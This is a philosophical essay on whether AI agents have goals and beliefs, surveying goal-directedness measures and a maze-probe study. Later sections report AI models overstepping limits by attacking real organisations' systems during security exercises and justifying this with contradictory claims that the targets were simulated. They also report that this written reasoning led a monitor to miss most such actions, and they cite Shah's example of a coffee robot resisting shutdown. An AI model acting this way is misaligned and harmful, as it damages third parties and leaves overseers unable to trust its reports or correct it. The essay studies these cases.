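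MEG doesn't always distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects one outcome only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. So if the woman can calm her guest only by serving tea, she will score at least as high for serving tea as for calming the guest.

MEG also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any system that behaves predictably gets the highest score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so we have to exclude the system's own actions from those outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

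MEG is much too easy to pass as a test for goals in a demanding sense. A thermostat that always turns the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. The copy of DQN that Butlin didn't count as an agent would score the same as DQN. A rat that presses a lever out of habit would score the same as one that wants the pellets, as long as nobody devalued the pellets. Shea would call all of these systems outcome-directed, and MEG doesn't show which of them are also goal-directed.

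### Ability and effort

When a system does badly, we may not know whether it lacked the ability or wasn't really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

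A system that does as well as it can scores 1, even if that isn't very well.

They tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were inaccurate, so it had to take several to get a good estimate. They first tested how well each model measured a single block as its only task, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that well. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and the calculated height is 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

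Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built its towers without doing so. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of the main tasks, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

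These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. A more lasting limitation is that the method measures something like effort. A woman who makes tea half-heartedly still has the goal of making tea, and a thermostat scores 1 if it has no unused abilities. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly. So a model that measures each block only once may have several goals rather than one weak goal.

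### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with a search for inner representations. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a map made of text characters that showed walls, a goal square and the model's position. The model had to reach the goal one step at a time, and it could reason in writing before it moved. The researchers used five map sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and six wall densities, with ten maps for each combination and ten runs on each map.

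They compared each move with the best possible route. The model always moved in an optimal direction on maps without inner walls, but on the densest mazes it did so only 66.6% of the time. It also did worse on larger maps. Rotating or reflecting a map, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply drifting towards one corner.

The next experiments added objects to the maps. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On maps with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% on the same maps without a key.

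With the door gone, the key was useless, much like a devalued pellet. The model usually ignored it, as a goal-directed rat would, but not always. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress, and that this association sometimes interfered with following its instructions.

A probe trained to work out from the model's inner activity what each square contained was right about 70% of the time. It nearly always found the goal and the model's position, but it often marked neighbouring squares as well, and it was worse at finding walls. Even on the largest maps, its best guess for the goal's position was on average less than two steps from the real one.

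Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time from the activity just before the model began to reason, and 66.5% of the time from the activity just after it finished. Guessing would give 25%. The probe predicted five moves in a row only 7.3% of the time, though guessing would give 0.1%. Longer plans and the map were both easier to read from the activity before reasoning than after it. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning may shift the model's focus from the maze as a whole to the next move.

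They then asked whether the model's moves made sense given the map they had decoded, even if they were wrong on the real one.

| Map size | Best moves on the real map | Best moves on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best moves on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
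| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes would have been correct moves if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a mistake would fit a slightly wrong map by chance. Chance could explain quite a lot, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open map. Consistent with this, the share of mistakes that fitted the decoded map was highest on maps with few walls, at 88.4%, and lowest in the densest mazes, at 37.4%.

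### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

One problem with measuring goals is that any goal can be described more or less specifically. A mouse that runs towards some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or anything to eat, and it might want it now or be happy to have it tomorrow. In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a system in a small grid world had to reach any of several adjacent squares, and it always went to the nearest ones. It scored higher for the goal of reaching just those squares than for the goal the researchers had given it.

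Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG assumes a single agent in a world that doesn't respond to it. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. But this is a practical difficulty, and they accept that a goal may exist even when we can't measure it.

They argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different systems may pursue the same goal in different ways. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, since a mouse can be searching for cheese even if it represents only something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

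In the maze study, Arghal and colleagues examined one model's activity while it worked, not the weights of many separate networks, and their probe located the goal square fairly reliably. So the failure of those classifiers doesn't show that goals leave no readable trace. But the probe's success doesn't show that the model was trying to reach the square, because a model trying to avoid it would also need to represent its location. The study therefore doesn't refute the claim that we can't find goals themselves by looking inside a model.

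The maze study also shows that experiments can narrow down the description of a goal. Rotating the maps ruled out a preference for one corner, and adding a useless key showed that keys attracted the model to some extent. The model's goal could still be described in several ways, such as reaching the goal square, obeying the user or finishing the game, and no set of experiments could rule out all but one.

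Rajcic and Søgaard seem right that there is no single correct score for how goal-directed a system is, but we can still objectively measure whether it is directed at one outcome rather than another. We can say that Anscombe's man is intentionally pumping water and not intentionally frightening a squirrel, even if we can't list every description under which he acts intentionally. MacDermott and colleagues already say that a score is relative to a choice of outcomes, but that doesn't make it subjective. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, and everyone who uses the same frame gets the same speed. Likewise, anyone who repeated the test with the useless key should get roughly the same result.

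### Inferring beliefs and goals together

These measures face a more serious difficulty, which Bennett described in animals. An animal's behaviour shows what it wants only if we know what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the problem can be worse with language models. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and so infer its beliefs from its behaviour. We are often unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes.

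The mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time may have a perfect sense of smell and only a mild interest in cheese, or it may badly want the cheese but have a nose that misleads it one time in five. Its MEG is 0.19 in both cases. A mouse that always runs away may hate cheese, or it may love cheese and always smell it on the wrong side. According to Arghal and colleagues, Alexis Bellot and colleagues have proved that differences between an agent's picture of the world and the real world strictly limit what we can learn about its goals from its behaviour.

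We could tell the first two mice apart by putting the cheese in plain sight, which should help the one with the bad nose. Heyes and Dickinson's tests of rats similarly change what an action causes or what its outcome is worth, but not both at once.

This is harder with a language model, because we usually change its situation by changing the text it reads, which may affect its beliefs and its goals together. That may be what happened when the user named the explosive. A model can also treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think its belief about itself had really changed. In other scenarios, which models tended to find less plausible, Gemini almost always dropped its role when they told it to stop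 role-playing.

Smith and colleagues also note that a chatbot only produces text, so we have little to compare its words with. An agent that edits files may be easier to study, since its actions can contradict what it says.

Another approach is to build agents with separate beliefs and goals. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe agents that store probabilities for the possible states of the world in one place and preferences among observations in another. The agent chooses actions that it expects to bring about what it prefers or reduce its uncertainty. Because its beliefs and goals are stored separately, we can read both. Wilson and colleagues explicitly model this design on Davidson's account of action. This approach doesn't solve the problem for language models, since nobody designed them with separate places for beliefs and preferences.

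### Which measures bear on belief

| Measure | What a high score or positive result shows | Does it bear on belief? |
|---|---|---|
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | The behaviour fits the pursuit of an outcome | No |
| Use of abilities (Everitt and colleagues) | The system does about as well as it can at a given task | No |
| Behavioural intention (Ward and colleagues) | The behaviour changes once the outcome is certain | Only if the system chooses nearly optimally |
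| Subjective intention (Ward and colleagues) | The system acts in order to cause the outcome | Yes, but we must already know its beliefs |
| Decoded maps (Arghal and colleagues) | The system's moves fit a rough inner map | Yes, directly |

The first two measures detect only outcome-directedness. The behavioural test for intention is more demanding. Like the devaluation test, it shows whether an agent stops when it no longer has a reason to act. But Ward and colleagues counted any meaningful change in GPT-4's answers as a change of policy. By that standard, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it switches off if a fire has already warmed it.

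The maze study comes closest to testing for belief among the existing tests on language models, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers trained the probe to recover the real map, so when the decoded map is wrong, we don't know whether the model had a false belief or the probe misread the model. They also let the model see the whole maze, because it did badly when they hid parts of it. The model therefore had few opportunities to be mistaken, and false beliefs are the best evidence that belief explains an action, as with Davidson's man who meant to fly to London and boarded the wrong plane.

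A two-level theorist would also want to know whether the inner map guides the moves. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's inner activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the map or just before it gave its move. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. So the model has information about the maze that fits most of what it does, but we don't yet know whether it uses the map that the probe found to choose its moves.

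## Does attributing goals to AI agents depend on settling the dispute about action?

Given how little we know about what guides a language model's choices, someone might conclude that we should stop talking about the goals of AI agents until philosophers agree on what intentional action is. The argument would go like this:

1. An AI system has goals only if it can act intentionally.
2. Whether it can act intentionally depends on whether a one-level or a two-level account is right.
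3. Philosophers haven't settled which account is right.
4. So nobody can yet say whether an AI system has goals.

*Machine Intentions* describes similar arguments for the stronger claim that machines can't be agents at all. Their premises are that every genuine agent must have a certain property and that no machine can have it. In the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's version, the property is the ability to form intentions. The argument above is more cautious, since its conclusion is only that we should wait. But waiting also has drawbacks, because engineers and courts already have to decide what to expect from these systems.

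### Must a system act intentionally to have goals?

Some researchers do tie agency to intentional action. Wilson and colleagues, for example, say that agency implies the capacity for intentional action, which they think requires mental states that cause the action. On that definition, a system without beliefs isn't an agent and presumably has no goals.

Many philosophers, including Frankfurt, use "goal" more loosely. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives an even less demanding, minimal definition, on which a system has a goal if it seeks some state in many different situations and maintains it when something disturbs it. Like Dennett, Dung adds that talk of "seeking" is justified if it helps us predict, understand or control the system. Bacteria and chess programs have goals on this definition. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking any state, and we learn nothing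 by saying that it wants to get its sums right.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) discuss a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner. The larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when there is enough dust. They see little reason to deny that these are agents, as long as we remember how little they can do. A speck of dust in a draught might happen to follow the same path as the larva, but nothing in the speck organises its movement around a result.

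An opponent could say that this changes the subject, because if "goal" means what an agent intends, then only something that can act intentionally has goals, and the larva is irrelevant. That is fair, but then the argument is a reason to wait only before ascribing goals in that demanding sense. We can still say that a coding agent is trying to fix a bug in the sense in which the vacuum cleaner is trying to clean the floor. This looser sense is older than today's AI companies. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, dates the interest of philosophers of science in goals to the 1940s, and explains it partly by the spread of cybernetic systems, which are machines that regulate themselves.

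### Would settling the dispute give us the answer?

The next step is the claim that whether a system acts intentionally depends on which kind of account is right. We can check this by applying the main accounts to four systems: a thermostat that can both heat and cool a room; the model-free game player DQN; the game player R-Max, which searches ahead; and a coding agent built on a language model.

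| What having a goal requires | Thermostat | Model-free game player | Game player that searches ahead | Language-model agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascribing the goal gives the best predictions (Dennett) | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it behaves consistently enough |
| The system learned from the consequences of its outputs (Butlin) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its training rewarded the results of whole tasks |
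| An inner state represents the outcome and guides behaviour (representationalists) | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes | Not known |
| It acts on what it expects and what it wants (Heyes and Dickinson) | No | No | Yes | Not known |
| A belief and a pro attitude cause the action, and belief requires language (Davidson) | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| It keeps itself in existence (Barandiaran) | No | No | No | No |

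The thermostat's "perhaps" is the strangest entry. If we turn the dial up one degree, the room ends up about one degree warmer, and the thermostat can reach the set temperature by heating or by cooling. So the dial's setting seems to meet both of Ward's conditions for representing an outcome, while nothing in DQN clearly represents the treasure it is heading for. Representationalists might answer that the setting is too simple to count as a representation, but they would then need to add a condition to Ward's two.

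Philosophers on the same side of the dispute between one-level and two-level accounts can disagree about whether an AI agent has goals. Butlin and Barandiaran disagree about both game players, though neither's condition involves belief. Dennett and Davidson both explain action by beliefs and desires, and they disagree about the same two systems. So even if every philosopher accepted a one-level account, we would still need to know which one before we could say whether DQN has goals.

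The last column is uncertain for a different reason. Several entries are conditional or unknown because we don't know enough about the system, such as how its developers trained it or whether anything inside it represents the repaired bug. We also don't know how coherent its goals are, a requirement that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked, according to Shea (2026) in *Representation and Agency*. Philosophers can tell us that these facts matter, but finding them out takes empirical research.

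Even while the dispute is unsettled, it seems reasonable to ascribe goals to the player that searches ahead. On four of the six accounts, it has goals. Davidson's account excludes it because it lacks language, but that requirement is the least convincing part of his theory. Someone who accepts Barandiaran's account, the remaining one, will disagree.

### Dropping the single question

Perhaps we shouldn't ask for one verdict. At the 2026 symposium that Facal reports, Jeff Sebo distinguished three kinds of agency. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour and some ability to adapt. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency also involves reflecting on those states and revising them in the light of reasons, as adult humans can. Sebo recommended that we stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and ask instead about the capacities that matter for the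 moral question we face.

Dung goes further and rates systems on five dimensions, which need not rise and fall together:

- goal-directedness, from the minimal kind up to control by separate representations of outcomes and their value
- autonomy, which is greater if the system starts its own behaviour and learns how to behave
- efficacy, or how far it can affect the world without someone else's help
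- planning
- intentionality, meaning the ability to act for reasons

On this scheme, a chatbot that only answers prompts scores very low on autonomy and efficacy, whatever it scores on goals. A coding agent scores higher because it can change files itself. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has little efficacy but scores highly on everything else. A single scale from "tool" to "agent" would not show these differences.

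These proposals narrow the dispute about action without removing it. Dung still has to say what counts as acting for a reason, and here he takes a side. Butlin thinks that systems which search ahead act for reasons. Dung replies that if this were enough, behaviour guided by motor representations that a person can't reflect on might count as intentional too. He therefore suggests that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons are together sufficient for intentional agency, but leaves open whether they are necessary. Someone who thinks that reaching for a cup is intentional in its own right will reject that argument, but can still accept Dung's other four ratings.

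Lawyers already do something like this. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer, impute and sometimes even invent intent, because they need it to allocate blame or decide whether a contract is binding. On their view, legal intent has never simply been a report of what was in someone's mind. So one could say that an AI system "intended" to make an offer for the purposes of contract law without claiming anything about its inner life.

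If the standard for attributing goals can vary, a company could advertise an agent that pursues its customers' goals, then say in court that the agent is a mere tool with no goals of its own. To prevent this, the purpose of the attribution has to determine the standard, and the same standard has to apply to everyone who attributes goals for that purpose.

### Predicting what an AI system will do

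Outcome-directedness isn't always enough for prediction, because how a system works inside can affect what it does when conditions change. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an early post on AI risk by the researcher Rohin Shah from 2018, illustrates this with two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a huge table. They make exactly the same moves. But if the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone.

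So a record of past success is not enough, and we need to know how the system will behave when things change. But we don't need a theory of intentional action for that. We can predict that the first program will handle the new rule without deciding whether it has beliefs, as long as we know that it computes its moves from the rules or have seen it handle some other change.

People also see goals too readily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions experiments in which simple patterns of motion looked to people like living things with intentions, and warns that a system can invite intentional descriptions without having any intentionality. This is a good reason not to trust impressions, but a weaker objection to ascribing goals on the basis of predictions, because a prediction can fail. If we say that the program with the table is trying to win, our prediction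 will fail as soon as the rules change.

### Do arguments about dangerous AI need goals?

Shah's post was about what he called the Misspecified Goal argument, according to which very intelligent AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and will work against us if those goals are even slightly wrong. For example, a robot with the goal of fetching coffee would have a reason to stop people switching it off. Shah agreed that such an argument works for systems that have goals, but he questioned why we should expect intelligent systems to have them.

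He distinguished two things that people might mean when they say that an AI system pursues a goal. They might mean that assuming the goal lets us predict accurately what the system will do in new situations, in which case the argument has some force. Or they might mean only that we know so little about the system that a goal is our best guess. It would be a mistake to apply that guess to extreme situations, where we should be much less certain. People once explained rain and the complexity of living things by a designer's purposes, and stopped when they found better explanations. Perhaps we ascribe goals to clever machines because we lack a better explanation there too.

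A commenter replied with a version of the argument that doesn't assume that intelligence brings goals. People have goals, and they will be tempted to build machines that are better at achieving them. Others will then want similar machines to compete. If nobody has learned how to specify the machines' goals properly by then, the results could be catastrophic. Shah thought this was a good argument, but said it left room for solutions other than making goal-directed machines safe. He had also suggested that a system that pursues a goal only because another agent has it is not itself goal-directed. He later gave this up, but still thought there was an important difference between such a system and one with its own goals.

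Eight years later, developers do build agents to pursue goals, so there is no longer any need to argue that they will. Chai and Railton think the risk comes from how people use these agents. Someone who takes a driverless taxi can't specify every turn, and someone who asks a coding agent to build a program can't specify every step. The system has to choose the means, and people lose some control over what it does along the way. This argument assumes only that the system pursues an outcome flexibly, which every account of intentional action allows, even if Barandiaran would prefer a word other than "goal".

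It is still unclear how firmly present systems hold on to their goals. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it really stores information about a goal or only appears to. A system that stores its goal would probably return to it after a disturbance, and so would be harder to stop. This is a question about mechanism, and an engineer could answer it without taking a position on whether simply reaching for a cup involves belief.

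### A real case

In 2026, Anthropic had to explain some harmful behaviour by its Claude models. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate exercise, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with the internet deliberately switched on. It reports that one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, overstepped the intended limits in nine of 43 runs.

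The company first said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this claim and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now blames the models' tendencies to discount evidence that their surroundings were real and to continue the task even when this could do harm. These two tendencies look rather like Davidson's belief and pro attitude, since the first concerns what the models took to be real and the second concerns what they were pursuing.

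The models differed in the first part. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company could be reached from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. On Davidson's account, the model is like the man who boarded the plane to London, Ontario, because it intentionally attacked a real company but did not intentionally attack without permission.

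An unnamed research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. When researchers reran it from a late point in the incident, it stopped its attack within ten actions in 5.5% of the runs. It always stopped when they began its written reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never did when the statement said that everything was simulated. The model seems to have a state that functions like a belief, since changing that state changed what the model did. But the statement may also have worked as an instruction to behave accordingly, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

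Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model's reasoning had clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1% of its actions. The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to a harmful plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step in about 45% of runs either way.

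This resembles the case of Davidson's driver, who has a reason to signal a turn but raises his arm to wave. If Mythos 5 went on whether or not it said that the target might be real, then "this is only a simulation" probably wasn't its reason for going on and looks more like an excuse. But when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never continued by that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So perhaps it did act on its view of whether the target was real, but needed to be very sure that it was before it would stop.

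An interpretationist would read the same evidence differently, looking for the beliefs and desires that best fit everything the model did. "It thought it was in a simulation" fits the transcript, but "it wanted to finish the task and hardly cared whether the target was real" fits the experiments better. Neither fits perfectly, because the model gave contradictory answers when the researchers questioned it. Once, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when asked why it was carrying on.

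On Butlin's view, we would look at the model's training. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying, correctly, that the website or program was simulated. Training therefore gave the model no chance to learn the difference between finishing a task inside a simulation and finishing it anywhere. Anthropic had also left out some exercises in which the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting this. When the researchers trained a version with more of these exercises, it averaged 2.8 out of 10 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

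Representationalists would want evidence about what happens inside the model. The researchers used tools that translate a model's inner activity into words. In 19% of the actions where the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tools' output gave some sign that the model registered them as real. But such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

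A one-level theorist might be most interested in what Anthropic calls momentum. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems the exercise covered, it stopped at once in 90% of runs. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. The model seems to have continued because of its own recent activity, much as a person might from habit, without any new judgement about the task. But it also spent hours looking for one way after another to get the same software published, and only something like a goal explains why those attempts belong together.

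Every account that ascribes goals to the models allows that they were pursuing the task they had been given. Anthropic found no sign of any further goal. That finding mattered most for judging the danger, because a model with hidden aims of its own would be much more worrying.

The disagreement about belief mattered in practice, though. If a model does harm because it is mistaken about its surroundings, better information should help, while a model that doesn't care about the harm needs different training. Relying on the model's own account of its beliefs also caused problems. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Anthropic says that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but they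 still learned a good deal by changing the evidence and watching what happened, which didn't require them to agree first.

### Who is responsible?

People might worry that if an AI agent has goals, it will be blamed for what it does and its makers won't be. Some philosophers of action respond that human goals are part of what makes an AI system an agent at all. They accept that such a system can be autonomous in the sense of pursuing goals. But they argue that it can't be morally responsible, because it depends on the goals and values that people built into it, and that we should look at how people designed and deployed it.

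The conclusion seems right about present systems, but the reason is doubtful, because a plumber who takes on a customer's goal is still responsible if he does the repair badly. Responsibility seems to require more than having goals, whoever they came from. *Can AI systems have free will?*, by the philosopher Christian List, sets out three conditions for free will, which many people consider necessary for responsibility. The agent must act on states such as beliefs and desires, have alternatives to choose from, and control what it does through those states. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase doesn't meet these conditions. List argues that we should decide whether an AI system meets them by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it that way, so he doesn't rule out that a machine could.

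Sebo connects responsibility more with intentional and rational agency than with minimal agency. The unnamed research model gives some idea of how far present systems are from rational agency. When researchers asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. But in 210 of those 225 cases it went on with the task, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it would do. Whenever the researchers suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed. So it could describe a reason and criticise its own thinking, but this had little effect on what it did next. People do this too, but we wouldn't usually call it acting rationally.

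Many human decisions can also be examined. Someone misconfigured the exercises, and someone chose which training to leave out. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible, tried eight times to leave but had no way out, and only then looked for other targets. The unnamed model abandoned its task in every rerun where the instructions offered a way to do so and its original target had just gone down. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that AI companies could face criminal investigations if the victims complained. A prosecutor could investigate without deciding whether the model had intentions, because the investigation would concern what the company knew and did.

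### Can things go well or badly for an AI agent?

The philosophical questions are hardest to avoid when we attribute goals to AI agents to assess their welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for them. They reason that, on one leading theory of wellbeing, an individual's life goes better when its desires are satisfied, so if an AI system has desires, its life can go well or badly.

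Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controls each resident, and a file records the resident's observations, plans and aims in ordinary sentences. One resident began with the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited everyone in the town, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers to plan the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it would be very hard to explain these conversations without mentioning the party.

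Whether this was a desire depends on the theory:

| Theory of desire or belief | Verdict on a system that isn't conscious |
|---|---|
| A desire is a disposition to bring something about, given one's beliefs | The resident has desires, and much simpler systems may too |
| Beliefs and desires are whatever best makes sense of behaviour | The resident has desires |
| Belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences | At most a borderline believer |
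| To desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it | No desires |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour the theories that don't require consciousness. They point out that someone could act purely from duty, without any pleasure, and still want to do what they did, and that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires before we knew whether they were conscious. These examples are persuasive about desire in the sense that explains action. They are less persuasive about wellbeing, since a desire for the party could explain the resident's behaviour even if she would be no worse off if nobody came. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved that she would be worse off, but they think our uncertainty is enough to require us to rethink how we treat such systems.

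A system can have goals in the loose sense that is useful for prediction without having interests. We can say that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees, but nobody thinks that an open window harms it. To show that a system has interests, we need a theory of desire and a theory of wellbeing, and philosophers disagree about both.

Settling the dispute between one-level and two-level accounts would not help much in deciding whether AI agents have goals. If we learned that reaching for a cup is directed at the cup without any belief, we would know something about human movement, but we would be no nearer to knowing whether it matters to the resident of Smallville that her guests arrive.
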